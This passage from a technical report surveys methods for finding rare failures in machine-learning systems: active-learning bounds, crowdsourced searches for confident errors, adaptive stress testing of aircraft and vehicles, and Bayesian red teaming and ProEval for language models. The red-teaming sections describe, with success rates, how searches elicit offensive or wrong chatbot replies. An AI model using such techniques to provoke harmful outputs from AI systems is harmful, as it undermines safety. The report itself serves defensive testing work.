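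Random search needs 3 million tests to reach the same 95 per cent because it often retests slices. No acquisition function can therefore be more than about three times as efficient as random search. The first test has an expected information gain of only about 0.00002 bits, compared with 1 bit for the first picture in the darkness example. All the candidates have the same BALD score.

Once the tester has found one failure, the rest of the search takes far fewer labels. Suppose the failures fill a thousandth of the circle and the tester wants to locate both edges of that region to within a millionth of the circle. The tester has a 95 per cent chance of finding a first failure within 3,000 random labels. Two binary searches then find the edges with at most 20 labels each.

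Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2016) used this contrast in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* to argue that people should look for examples as well as label them. Their program can request labels, but it can also ask a person for a counterexample, an input that every hypothesis still under consideration gets wrong. At the start, the only hypothesis is that nothing fails, so the first counterexample is a failure. If the failures lie in k separate intervals on a line, the program needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) counterexample requests to reach an error rate of ε. For two intervals and an error rate of one in a million, that is about 22. The number of labels then grows with powers of log(1/ε) instead of with 1/ε.

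The proof assumes that the person always finds a counterexample if one exists. A real person can miss one, so a failed search does not prove that there are none. The result shows how many labels a single example can save, but the person still has to do the hard part of the search.

### Ways around the bound

The lower bound holds when failures could be anywhere, a "safe" label in one place reveals nothing about other places, and labels are the tester's only source of information. It holds even if every label is correct, as Dasgupta assumed, and errors would only make the search longer.

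A tester with a good prior doesn't have to treat every slice of the pool as equally likely to contain failures. Suppose a tester suspects that a medical chatbot's dangerous answers all concern very small patients, and that such questions make up a thousandth of the pool. If the tester is right, failures occur in one in 1,000 of those questions, compared with one in a million across the whole pool, and 3,000 labels give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If the suspicion is 90 per cent likely to be right, the overall chance of success is about 86 per cent. If it is wrong, testing only those questions will find no failures, however many are labelled.

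A good embedding reduces the number of groups that need testing. If it sorts a million questions into 1,000 groups, and the chatbot behaves the same way on every question in a group, then 1,000 tests, one per group, cover the whole pool. But if a group contains one dangerous question among harmless ones, a single test of that group could miss it.

Graded verdicts can also help find the first failure. If severity rises gradually towards the dangerous region, a tester can follow answers graded 4, 5 and 6 towards an 8 before any test has failed. But some failures give no such warning. For example, a chatbot that misplaces a decimal point may answer one question perfectly and give a fatal answer to the next.

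Dasgupta also describes how testing a different kind of input can help. In his example, the pool contains a few unusual points, and any boundary that cuts off a tiny slice of the ordinary points also splits the unusual ones in half. A binary search on the unusual points then leads to the rare slice. Suppose a chatbot ignores the decimal point in any number below 1. Few patients type such a number, but half the items in a list of unit conversions might contain one, so a tester who tried the list would notice the fault within a few tests. The tester must have such inputs, however, and Dasgupta notes that a pool may have to be enormous to contain any.

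### Failures made with high confidence

Many acquisition functions select inputs that the model is uncertain about, but a model can also be wrong with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier may rely on colour alone and confidently label a white dog as a cat. Researchers call such high-confidence errors unknown unknowns, and low-confidence errors known unknowns.

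Uncertainty sampling, which labels the candidates with the least certain predictions, is badly suited to finding unknown unknowns, which are errors the model makes with high confidence. The model misclassifies the white dogs confidently, so they would be labeled only after the pictures with less certain predictions had run out.

*Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) describes an experiment in which a model had to learn to recognise science posts in a collection of newsgroup posts, where about one in 80 was about science. With uncertainty sampling, the model improved quickly and then stopped improving for a long stretch. Throughout that stretch, it continued to confidently place groups of science posts in the other class.

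Attenberg and Provost worked for a company that kept advertisements off objectionable web pages, where the same problem cost money. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time on each class, it will miss hate speech on one page in 20,000. A reviewer checking pages at random would find about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged before finding one with hate speech that it had missed.

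In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to look for a classifier's mistakes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, submitted addresses of web pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each confirmed mistake. The payment was largest for mistakes the classifier made with the highest confidence. Separate, trusted reviewers decided what each page contained.

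The first versions of the task worked badly. Workers waited up to several hours to learn whether a page had succeeded. After the researchers added an immediate verdict from the classifier, many workers submitted harmless pages that it wrongly flagged, because these were much easier to find than hate speech it missed. Others submitted random pages and insisted the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each kind of mistake.

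| Classifier | Mistakes among pages that workers submitted | Mistakes in a random sample spread over confidence levels |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | 25% | 16% |

In a quarter of the mistakes that workers found, the classifier had put the probability that the page was harmless at 100 per cent, whereas most of the mistakes in the random sample were close calls. A new model could learn to recognise the mistakes that workers found, so they were not just isolated oddities. But a model trained on them did poorly on mistakes from the random sample, and vice versa, so the two methods found different kinds of mistake.

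The percentages probably overstate how often the workers succeeded. The workers could see the classifier's output before submitting a page, so the 27 per cent leaves out the pages they tried and didn't submit. The experiment shows that people can find high-confidence mistakes that sampling misses, but it doesn't measure how much effort finding each one takes.

Later projects gave the workers more guidance. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, Vandenhof (2019) used a program to summarize the model's confident predictions as readable rules and asked workers to find exceptions. For the white dog, such a rule might be "white animals are cats", and most people could think of an exception at once.

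### Searching for confident errors automatically

Lakkaraju and colleagues had a program do the searching and people do only the labelling. The program considers only candidates that the target system has put in one chosen class with a confidence above 0.65. It groups candidates with similar features and similar confidence, then treats the choice of which group to test as a multi-armed bandit problem, where each group has an unknown average reward. After testing one candidate from every group, it repeatedly picks the group with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for groups with few tests. It adjusts the average as it uses up a group's candidates.

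They tried the method on film reviews, subjective and objective sentences, product reviews and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, letting it test up to 20 per cent of the candidates. The errors were more concentrated in some groups than they would have been in random groups of the same sizes, with an entropy 32 to 37 per cent lower. On the pictures, the method beat random choice, uncertainty sampling and two rules that pick candidates unlike the training data. It tested many white and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, but few white cats.

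The method works only if errors cluster and the features distinguish one cluster from another. Otherwise, Lakkaraju and colleagues say, no program could do better than a blind search. The errors in their tests were also easier to find than most dangerous failures, because they had created some of them by removing whole subgroups from the training data, such as every dog that was not black.

Sorting candidates into groups does little to help find the first failure. Suppose a pool of a million questions contains 100 dangerous ones, and a program sorts the pool into 1,000 equal groups, with all 100 in the same group. Until a test finds a failure, the program has no reason to favour any group, so it spreads its tests evenly. The dangerous group needs about 29 tests for a 95 per cent chance of a failure, so the program makes about 29,000 tests across all the groups, compared with 30,000 for random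 search. After the first few failures, however, the program can concentrate on the dangerous group, where one question in ten is dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole pool.

### Active learning at a prevalence of 1 per cent

In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (October 2026), Silcock and Löwe tested whether active learning can find the parts of a rare class that its seed set leaves out. They used two collections of text. The first was AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, from which they removed articles until the target class made up 1 per cent. The second was a set of 39,565 social media comments, about 1.3 per cent of which were hate speech against a religious group.

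Silcock and Löwe started every run with 50 examples of the rare class and 50 other documents, chosen using labels they already had. In some runs, the rare examples came from the whole class. In others, they came from one part of it, to imitate the bias of a keyword search. The biased starting examples for news were all about world affairs, although the class also included sport, and those for hate speech were all aimed at Muslims, although the class covered eight religious groups. Silcock and Löwe then trained a small language model through ten rounds of 100 labels. They repeated each experiment 25 times with random choice and with eight selection rules.

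One of the rules, discriminative active learning (DAL), trains a second classifier to distinguish labelled documents from unlabelled ones and selects the unlabelled documents that look least like the labelled set. The table gives the results with biased seeds. "Omitted part found" is the share of test documents from the omitted part of the class that the final classifier recognised.

| Rule, and what it selects | News: F1 | News: omitted part found | Hate speech: F1 | Hate speech: omitted part found |
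|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.41 | 56% | 0.13 | 17% |
| Least confidence: predictions nearest 50% | 0.73 | 90% | 0.06 | 2% |
| BALD: disagreement between dropout samples | 0.68 | 87% | 0.10 | 9% |
| Core-Set: documents farthest from any labelled one | 0.69 | 90% | 0.10 | 16% |
| BADGE: a varied set of uncertain documents | 0.71 | 91% | 0.12 | 10% |
| CAL: predictions unlike those for similar labelled documents | 0.70 | 86% | 0.12 | 14% |
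| DAL: documents least like the labelled set | 0.63 | 91% | 0.16 | 55% |
| DAL, half from each predicted class | 0.67 | 91% | 0.18 | 37% |
| DAL, from a pool balanced by predicted class | 0.72 | 90% | 0.14 | 12% |

On the news articles, all eight rules did much better than random choice, and the biased seeds hardly mattered. Sports articles seem easy to recognise once a few are labelled. With unbiased seeds, the best rule reached an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.52 for random choice.

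On hate speech, six of the eight rules found less of the omitted part than random choice did. Least confidence selected 69 comments from the rare class, but only 39 per cent of them came from the omitted groups, which made up 64 per cent of the rare-class comments still in the pool. DAL selected 101 rare-class comments, 94 of them from the omitted groups. It does not use the classifier's predicted probabilities, so the classifier's confident mistakes about the omitted groups did not keep them out of the selection. That can't be the whole explanation, since Core-Set doesn't use the predictions either and did no better than random choice.

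DAL is therefore a reasonable choice for a tester who suspects that the seeds are one-sided, but the evidence for it comes from a single collection, and the test set contained only 63 comments from the omitted groups. Precision was also below 0.2 for every rule, so more than four in five of the comments the classifiers flagged were false alarms.

The study provides little evidence about finding a first failure, because every run began with 50 known failures. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, finding them by random sampling would take about 5,000 labels, five times as many as the active learning then used.

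Dangerous failures may be far rarer than 1 per cent. If a failure occurs once in a million candidates, a pool the size of the larger news collection, with 90,909 articles, would probably not contain any examples of it. Attenberg and Provost estimated that between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million pages were of the objectionable kinds their company looked for. When they reduced a class to one in 10,000 examples, neither uncertainty sampling nor random choice could reliably find a single member of it in 10,000 labels.

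### Where a seed set can come from

A past incident makes a convincing seed because the failure has already happened in real use. Attenberg and Provost mention an advertiser who complained about the pages where her advertisement had appeared, and those pages became training data. But a new system has no past incidents, and even in an established system somebody has to notice the failure first. Attenberg and colleagues contrast card fraud, which customers eventually report, with hate speech that gets past a filter, which may never be discovered. Many wrong answers from a medical chatbot could also go unnoticed, since a patient who recovers slowly may not suspect that the dose was wrong.

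Keyword search can be used before any incident has occurred and takes very little effort. In *Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early Stage Interactive Text Classification*, simulated users who searched for text as well as labelling samples gave a classifier its first rare examples without harming its performance on new data. The hate speech results don't necessarily conflict with this, because Silcock and Löwe found that biased seeds hardly changed the overall score there either. The seeds harmed performance on the groups they omitted, which an overall score can hide.

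It is hard to predict which part of a class a keyword will find. In Silcock and Löwe's example of news about contraception, "the pill" is too ambiguous to search for, while "birth control" looks precise but mostly finds articles with a Catholic perspective. Attenberg and Provost warn that if the tester uses the same keywords to build the test set, it will have the same gaps as the training data. Keywords also work better for some failures than for others. Hate speech contains distinctive words, but an answer that wrongly recommends 50 mg can use almost the same words as one that correctly recommends 5 mg.

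A person can search for examples more flexibly than is possible with a fixed list of keywords. Attenberg and Provost report that people using a search engine found several hundred pages of a rare class for about twice the price of labelling the same number of pages. In a simulation on the newsgroup posts, searching remained as good a use of money as uncertainty sampling until each example found cost about as much as eight labels. At that price, the best plan was to search first and switch to uncertainty sampling once new examples stopped improving the model much. However, each simulated search returned a random member of the rare class. People find the examples that come to mind or that a search engine ranks highly, so searching may be less valuable in practice.

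Experts can also write examples instead of finding them. A pharmacist might write questions about drugs with similar names, or about doses that depend on kidney function, even if nobody has asked the chatbot about them yet. This supplies the prior that the lower bound leaves out, but it fails when the system makes mistakes that no pharmacist would expect. A tester should therefore take seeds from several sources. The experiment with paid workers supports this, since the mistakes they found had little in common with those in the random sample.

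Language models can write examples much more cheaply than people can. *Illuminating Blind Spots* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) compared people with GPT-3.5, which newer models far surpass. The researchers swapped words for synonyms or changed letters to make texts that three classifiers got wrong with high confidence. The people and GPT-3.5 each suggested why an error had happened, or proposed a different weakness that the classifier might have, and then wrote a new example to match. Adding the new examples increased the training data by 2 per cent and reduced confident errors by an average of 19.5 per cent when GPT-3.5 wrote them and 16.8 per cent when people did. GPT-3.5's examples cost less than a tenth as much.

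The experiment measured how much the classifiers improved after retraining, not how many of the new examples made them fail, so it is only indirect evidence about finding failures. It also began with known errors. The method can turn one failure into many and may suggest new kinds, but someone still has to find the first one. A tester with no known failures would have to describe what counts as dangerous and ask the language model to write questions from the description alone.

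## Generating inputs when there is no dataset to search

The fifth condition is that the candidates exist before the search begins, that somebody can list them, and that they include the dangerous failures. In the darkness example, the tester had about 1,000 pictures spread along the whole line, so some were bound to lie close to w. A pool of a million medical questions may not include the one that leads to an overdose, because perhaps nobody has typed it.

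Testers can't list every possible input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words. They can instead describe the inputs with a small number of settings and search over those, or write new candidates as the search goes on. Engineers who test aircraft and cars usually search over settings, while testers of language models mostly have to write new candidates.

### Searching a simulator for likely accidents

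A simulator computes, moment by moment, how a vehicle and its surroundings will move. In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls whatever the vehicle does not, such as the wind or the steps of a pedestrian, and tries to cause an accident. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that an accident is almost always possible, since an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for anyone to react. They therefore look for the most probable sequence of events that ends in one:

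maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t being in E

Here s is the state of the simulation, a is what the search program does to the surroundings, and E is the set of states that count as failures.

The program learns by trial and error to earn the highest total reward. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes how to score each attempt. Each step loses points in proportion to the negative logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances lose more. An attempt that ends without an accident also receives a very large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Using logarithms to base 10, a collision that needs three disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, loses 3 points, while one that needs a single disturbance with a probability of one in a million loses 6, so the program learns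 to favor the first.

The tester can also make the penalty grow with the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. A near miss then scores better than a wide one, which steers the program toward collisions before it has caused any.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while random simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, it found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, conflicting messages between the aircraft led the system to give all three the same climb rate, so they drew closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this fault.

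The 18 per cent can't be read as an accident rate, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and the search then picked the pilots' manoeuvres. In nearly 6 million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of the system failed about 1.7 times in 10,000.

The search is feasible because a few numbers describe each moment. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. At each time step the program sets six numbers per pedestrian: two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's sensors. Over 100 steps that makes 600 numbers per pedestrian, but the program does not have to choose them separately, because a neural network takes the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car (four numbers) and produces the next six. The neural network method found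 collisions that were more probable than those found by a tree search, and it used fewer simulator steps. The collisions were not hard to find, however, because the simple driving program under test ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

Finding the most probable failure puts an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. But Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer warn that the search can settle on a local optimum and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. Lee and colleagues' aircraft search found no failure in 82 encounters, and they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Their simulator also gave the aircraft perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a failure caused by a faulty altitude reading.

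### Editing prompts from a pool

Six numbers cannot describe a prompt, and there is usually no equivalent of the distance between a car and a pedestrian. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, start from a pool and then search just beyond it. Red teaming means looking for a system's failures by trying to provoke them. Their method, Bayesian red teaming, works as follows:

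1. Collect a pool of remarks that people or a language model have written, and try a random sample of them on the chatbot.
2. Have a classifier score how offensive each reply is.
3. Fit a Gaussian process that predicts this score from a remark's embedding.
4. Choose the remark whose predicted score, minus a penalty for sharing words with earlier successes, offers the greatest expected improvement.
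5. In the editing version, replace a few words with alternatives that a language model suggests, and test the altered remark.

The editing version needs two Gaussian processes. One predicts the worst reply that any edit of a given remark could provoke, and the other compares edits of the chosen remark. The table shows the share of 20,000 tests that produced an offensive reply from BlenderBot, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters.

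| Pool | Random choice | Most offensive remarks first | Gaussian process | Gaussian process with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million remarks written by the model Bloom | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 39.1% |
| 500,000 remarks written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 70.8% |
| 116,000 remarks from human conversations | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 44.0% |

The last row shows how much a fixed pool can limit a search. If 1.1 per cent of the 116,000 remarks provoke an offensive reply, the pool contains about 1,300 failures. The Gaussian process found about 860 of them, so even a perfect selection rule could have found only a few hundred more. With edits, the search found about 8,800 failures, nearly seven times as many as the pool contained.

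A much simpler rule, sending the most offensive remarks first, beat the plain Gaussian process on two of the three pools, by a wide margin on one. Adding each remark's offensiveness to the Gaussian process's inputs raised its result on that pool from 11.4 to 52.5 per cent. Rude remarks tend to get rude replies, and this pattern was more useful than anything the surrogate had learned from the embeddings.

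Failures of that kind are also the least surprising. When Lee and colleagues removed offensive remarks from the Bloom pool, the success rate of their best method fell from 41.2 to 15.6 per cent, still far above the 0.6 per cent for random choice.

The classifier is another weak point, as they acknowledge, because a search for high scores will find replies it misjudges as well as truly offensive ones. Replacing a few words also keeps the new inputs close to the original. It could turn a question about a 12 kg child into one about a 1.2 kg child, but not into a long conversation in which the patient mentions kidney disease early on and asks about a dose much later.

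### Searching a list of concepts

In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) say that the stress testing used for aircraft is infeasible for large general-purpose models because there are too many possible actions. They still use reinforcement learning, but limit it to a short list of changes chosen by people. For image classifiers, the list has 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation. For text summarisers, it has 16 edits, such as adding a misspelling. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, it has 27 combinations of an attribute, a profession and a place.

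By the paper's count, the program found 499 failures in the image classifier AlexNet, compared with 33 for random search. It found 109 compared with 13 in EfficientNet, a more accurate classifier, and 85 compared with 31 in Stable Diffusion. A tester could check Stable Diffusion without a search by trying every prompt, since its 27 combinations and 21 sentence templates make only 567.

A longer list would need a search, but someone still has to decide what goes on it. Sagar and colleagues say that domain knowledge must narrow the possibilities first. They included professions in the Stable Diffusion test because they already suspected that the model linked some jobs to men. The program could find which combination of words produced the worst bias or image quality. It could not have discovered a problem involving age or disability, because nobody had listed those concepts.

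They also tried standard Bayesian optimisation, but it got stuck in local minima. Unlike their version, Bayesian red teaming used embeddings, a penalty for repetition and a large pool of starting points, so its success doesn't necessarily conflict with this result.

### Letting a language model write the tests

A language model can write whole questions instead of combining listed words. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reviews several programs that work this way. PAIR and TAP have one language model write a prompt, read the target system's reply and try again, but they often need a person to specify the harmful behaviour first. Rainbow Teaming evolves a varied collection of prompts but needs a great many tests. Some testing agents from 2025 play users with different personalities. They cover situations that single questions miss, but each test takes much more computation, so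 choosing tests well matters more.

ProEval, from Google DeepMind, uses a Gaussian process to guide a language model that writes questions. Huang and colleagues first train the Gaussian process on other models' results, scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If several models have answered the same questions, the average result on each question gives a first estimate of how likely the target system is to fail on it. The covariance between the results on two questions shows whether models that fail on one also tend to fail on the other.

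Suppose four earlier chatbots answered three medical questions. Two of them failed on questions A and B, which are about children's doses, but not on question C, which is about a herbal remedy. The other two failed only on C. Every question then starts with a predicted failure rate of 0.5. The covariance is 1/3 between A and B and −1/3 between A and C. If the target system fails on A, and the noise in each result has a variance of 1/12, the prediction for B becomes

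0.5 + [(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/12)] × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9

and the prediction for C falls to 0.1. One test has changed the predictions for two questions that the tester has not asked.

This method doesn't work for a newly written question because no other model has answered it. For such a question, ProEval uses embeddings, either directly from a standard model ("raw") or after a small network has adjusted them to fit earlier results ("tuned").

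To look for failures, ProEval uses a form of level-set estimation. With the report's symbols for predicted severity, standard deviation and threshold, the acquisition function is

score(x) = σ²(x) if μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The rule discards inputs outside the region of likely failures and picks the most uncertain one inside it. The number β controls the size of that region, which strongly affects which input is picked. In the earlier example of four medical questions, where τ was 8, only the reworded overdose qualifies with β = 0, so the rule picks a failure that the tester already knows about. With β = 1, the child's dose also qualifies, and the rule picks it because it is more uncertain. With β = 2, the random symbols qualify too and have the largest variance, so the rule picks them, the same poor choice that BALD makes.

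ProEval can stop there and test questions from the pool. It can also show the top-scoring questions to a language model as likely failures and ask for a new, harder one with the same features. The third version adds topics. It sorts the pool into topics and treats the choice of topic as a bandit problem, much as Lakkaraju and colleagues did with groups of candidates. If a topic has had n of the t tests so far, its score in the standard rule is

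failure rate so far + √(2 ln t / n)

After 100 tests across all topics, a topic with 32 failures in 80 tests scores 0.74 and one with no failures in 5 tests scores 1.36, so the second topic is tested next. The language model then receives likely failures from any topic, with an instruction to write inputs for the chosen topic that are hard for the same reasons.

### What ProEval found

In the main experiment, Gemini 3 Pro wrote questions to elicit wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps, and GSM8K contains arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. Each run was limited to 100 tests. The diversity score combines how evenly the failures are spread over topics with how different their embeddings are, and its formula limits it to at most 0.75.

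| Method | StrategyQA: failures | StrategyQA: diversity | GSM8K: failures | GSM8K: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, random choice | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Pool, ProEval (raw) | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| Pool, ProEval (tuned) | 46.0% | 0.51 | 28.0% | 0.58 |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| New questions from random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
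| New questions from likely failures (raw) | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
| New questions from likely failures (tuned) | 33.0% | 0.73 | 20.7% | 0.72 |
| Likely failures and topics (raw) | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |
| Likely failures and topics (tuned) | 33.0% | 0.73 | 20.7% | 0.73 |

Choosing from the pool raised the failure rate from 17.3 to 48 per cent on StrategyQA and from 7 to 30 per cent on GSM8K. When the language model wrote new arithmetic problems, they caused failures 6.3 per cent of the time if it was given random examples and 27.7 per cent if it was given likely failures. The instructions were the same, so the difference came from the choice of examples.

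The case for guidance is weaker on StrategyQA. Topic guidance produced failures in 26 or 33 per cent of tests, depending on the embedding, compared with 30.3 per cent without guidance. Huang and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat unguided generation on all five target systems they tested, but the 26 per cent result is an exception. Guidance had a clear advantage on the other four systems. With GPT-5, for example, topic guidance with tuned embeddings produced failures in 18.9 per cent of StrategyQA tests, compared with 5.1 per cent without guidance.

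The unguided failure rate of 30.3 per cent is odd, because the same method caused fewer failures in weaker models (20.5 per cent in Gemma 3 27B, for instance). The unguided questions also had by far the least varied embeddings. Perhaps the language model happened to write a type of question that Gemini 2.5 Flash often fails, and then kept repeating it.

These failures are wrong answers to puzzles. None is dangerous, and they are common. Random selection from the pool found a first failure after about 9 tests on StrategyQA and 12 on GSM8K. The experiment therefore shows that ProEval can find more failures of a kind that is already easy to find. If only one input in a million caused a failure, the Gaussian process would have had no failures from the target system to learn from and would have had to rely entirely on other models' results.

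### Learning from other models

ProEval's second task is to estimate how often a system fails across a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. It predicts the result for every question and averages the predictions, a method called Bayesian quadrature. It then picks the question that would most reduce the variance of that average. As in the linear regression at the start of this report, the choice does not depend on the verdicts, so a tester can choose a batch of questions in advance.

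Huang and colleagues tested this on nine benchmarks with a budget of 1 per cent of the questions, or between 7 and 20 tests. The table shows their errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percentage points, averaged over the nine benchmarks.

| Basis for the predictions | Questions chosen at random | Questions chosen by ProEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (the failure rate in the sample) | 6.7 | not applicable |
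| Other models' results on the same questions | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Tuned embeddings | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Raw embeddings | 9.2 | 10.6 |

Using other models' results made the biggest difference, cutting the error from 6.7 to 2.7 points even with random questions. Active selection reduced it further to 1.5. This version also had smaller errors on every benchmark than four forms of active testing, an older way to estimate failure rates from selected tests. With embeddings, however, active selection increased the average error, and the version with raw embeddings did worse than plain random sampling on seven of the nine benchmarks. The figures for random questions are averages of five runs, while those for active selection come from one run each, so small differences mean little. The pattern still fits the second condition, since choosing tests by a model's uncertainty helps only if that uncertainty is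 reliable.

The same raw embeddings worked well for finding failures, where a good ranking is enough, but not for estimating a rate.

Other models' results can also mislead. Gemma 3 12B is much weaker at arithmetic than most of the models ProEval learned from. On GSM8K, the version of ProEval that used those models' results gave an estimate of Gemma's failure rate that was off by 29.8 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. Huang and colleagues propose grouping models by their patterns of mistakes, learning only from the target system's group, and giving no estimate if that group has fewer than three members. They also prove a limit on the error, but it is informative only when there are more earlier models than questions, and the experiments had at most 15 earlier models and at least 700 questions.

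For dangerous failures, the greatest risk is a fault that only the new system has. If every earlier model answered a question safely, the question's average result, its variance, and its covariance with every other question are all 0. The Gaussian process then treats the question as certainly safe. Failures on other questions can't change that prediction, and the acquisition function never selects the question, whatever the value of β. Embeddings avoid this problem because they give every question some uncertainty, which is a reason to use them despite their larger errors.

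### One fault in many forms

Rewarding a program for each failure it finds does little to make it look for new kinds. Suppose 100 rewordings of a known overdose question produce 90 failures, and 100 questions about a drug that earlier tests did not cover produce 5. The program gets more reward from the rewordings, although the tester learns more from the 5 failures on the new drug.

Researchers disagree about whether concentration is a problem. It would lower ProEval's diversity score, but Sagar and colleagues count low entropy as a success because it shows that their program has settled on the changes that cause the most failures. They want to find the worst weakness, retrain the model to remove it and search again. For AlexNet, entropy fell from 6.92 bits with random search to 5.69 bits with their program, equivalent to spreading the failures evenly over about 52 of the 125 changes instead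 of 121.

ProEval's selections from the pool were less diverse than random ones, with diversity scores of 0.54 or 0.51 compared with 0.59 on StrategyQA. Writing new questions raised the score, but the topics contributed little. Adding them changed the score from 0.71 to 0.74 on StrategyQA and left it at 0.73 on GSM8K (with raw embeddings). 100 tests may be too few for the bandit to help. The standard rule tries every topic once before it favours any, so with 50 topics it would use half the tests on that first round.

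A high diversity score also doesn't show that the failures have different causes. Bayesian red teaming measures diversity by shared words, and ProEval by topics and embeddings. Suppose a chatbot misreads decimal points, and a language model writes one question about this for each of 50 drugs. The words, topics and embeddings all vary, but there is only one fault. ProEval's topic method encourages this because it prompts the language model to apply a known difficulty to a new topic. Two of the nine StrategyQA failures that Huang and colleagues print as examples are about doing a manual task in the dark, and two are about a proofreader at a popular magazine.

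Repeated failures can be useful because they show how widely a fault extends. But to count separate faults, someone has to work out why each answer went wrong. Lee and colleagues sorted the failures in the aircraft encounters by hand according to cause, such as two aircraft crossing in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, or a sharp turn.

### Whether the failures are real

Newly written questions lack the checked answers that usually come with questions from existing benchmarks. In ProEval's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and supplied the answers used to mark the target system's replies. If Gemini's answer was wrong, a correct reply would count as a failure.

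To measure this, four of the researchers solved 80 randomly chosen questions themselves. Gemini 3 Pro had answered 72 of them correctly, or 90 per cent. On five of the other eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, so these failures were missed. On two it gave a different wrong answer, which was correctly marked as a failure, though for the wrong reason. On the last it gave the right answer with faulty reasoning. Huang and colleagues conclude that the true failure rate is higher than they report.

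That is a reasonable reading of these 80 questions, but it does not show whether the failures on the list are real. The sample came from all the questions, including those the target system answered correctly, and errors may be more common among the ones marked as failures. Asking for harder questions can also produce unclear ones, and the paper's list of the target system's failures includes two examples. One describes a rug with four identical square panels and asks how much of the interior they leave uncovered, but never gives the size of the squares. If they are as large as possible, the answer is 48 square feet when they form a block and 63 when they form a row. The other asks whether someone can use a typewriter in a completely dark room, which a touch typist could.

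A tester would need a stricter check for dangerous failures. A pharmacist could read each question before anyone looks at the chatbot's answer, and discard questions that no patient could reasonably ask or that have no clear safe answer. The pharmacist would then judge the chatbot's answers to the remaining questions without relying on the language model that wrote the questions.

### Failures outside the reach of the search

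Each of these methods replaces a fixed list of candidates with a larger set, but that set is also limited. Adaptive stress testing can use only the events that its simulator includes. Bayesian red teaming tries only inputs that differ by a few words from one in its pool, and Sagar and colleagues' program uses only the concepts on its list. ProEval can in principle write anything, but it takes its examples and topics from a pool and tests only what its language model is likely to write.

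If the language model writes a certain kind of question once in 10 million attempts, 100 tests have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one. The acquisition function influences the search only through the examples it supplies, so it can't help if none of them point towards that kind of question.

A better language model can generate a wider range of inputs. With GPT-5 writing the StrategyQA questions, the topic method (with raw embeddings) caused failures in 41.5 per cent of tests, compared with 26.3 per cent when the much smaller Gemma 3 27B wrote them. But a capable model may share the target system's mistakes, especially if the same company trained both. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got five questions wrong in the same way. If both models wrongly classed a herbal remedy as safe with a blood thinner, the model writing the questions would probably not write one about the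 combination, and would mark a dangerous answer as correct if the question came up anyway.

Using language models from several developers and drawing topics from outside the pool both reduce this risk. For example, a hospital's list of reported medication errors might include drug combinations that no language model would include in its questions. Neither step can establish that the search covers every dangerous failure, because the tester has no list of those failures to compare it with.

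## Failures too improbable to see by ordinary sampling

The sixth condition is that one test settles a candidate. The darkness example met it because the classifier would have given the same answer each time it saw the same picture, and anyone could tell whether that answer was right. Language models break this condition because they write partly at random. For each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. A chatbot that answers a question safely once may therefore give a dangerous answer when asked again.

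Each prompt therefore has its own failure probability p, the chance that a single response to it is a failure. (This p belongs to one prompt, unlike the prevalence of failures across prompts.) If the responses are independent, the chance that N of them are all safe is

(1 − p)^N

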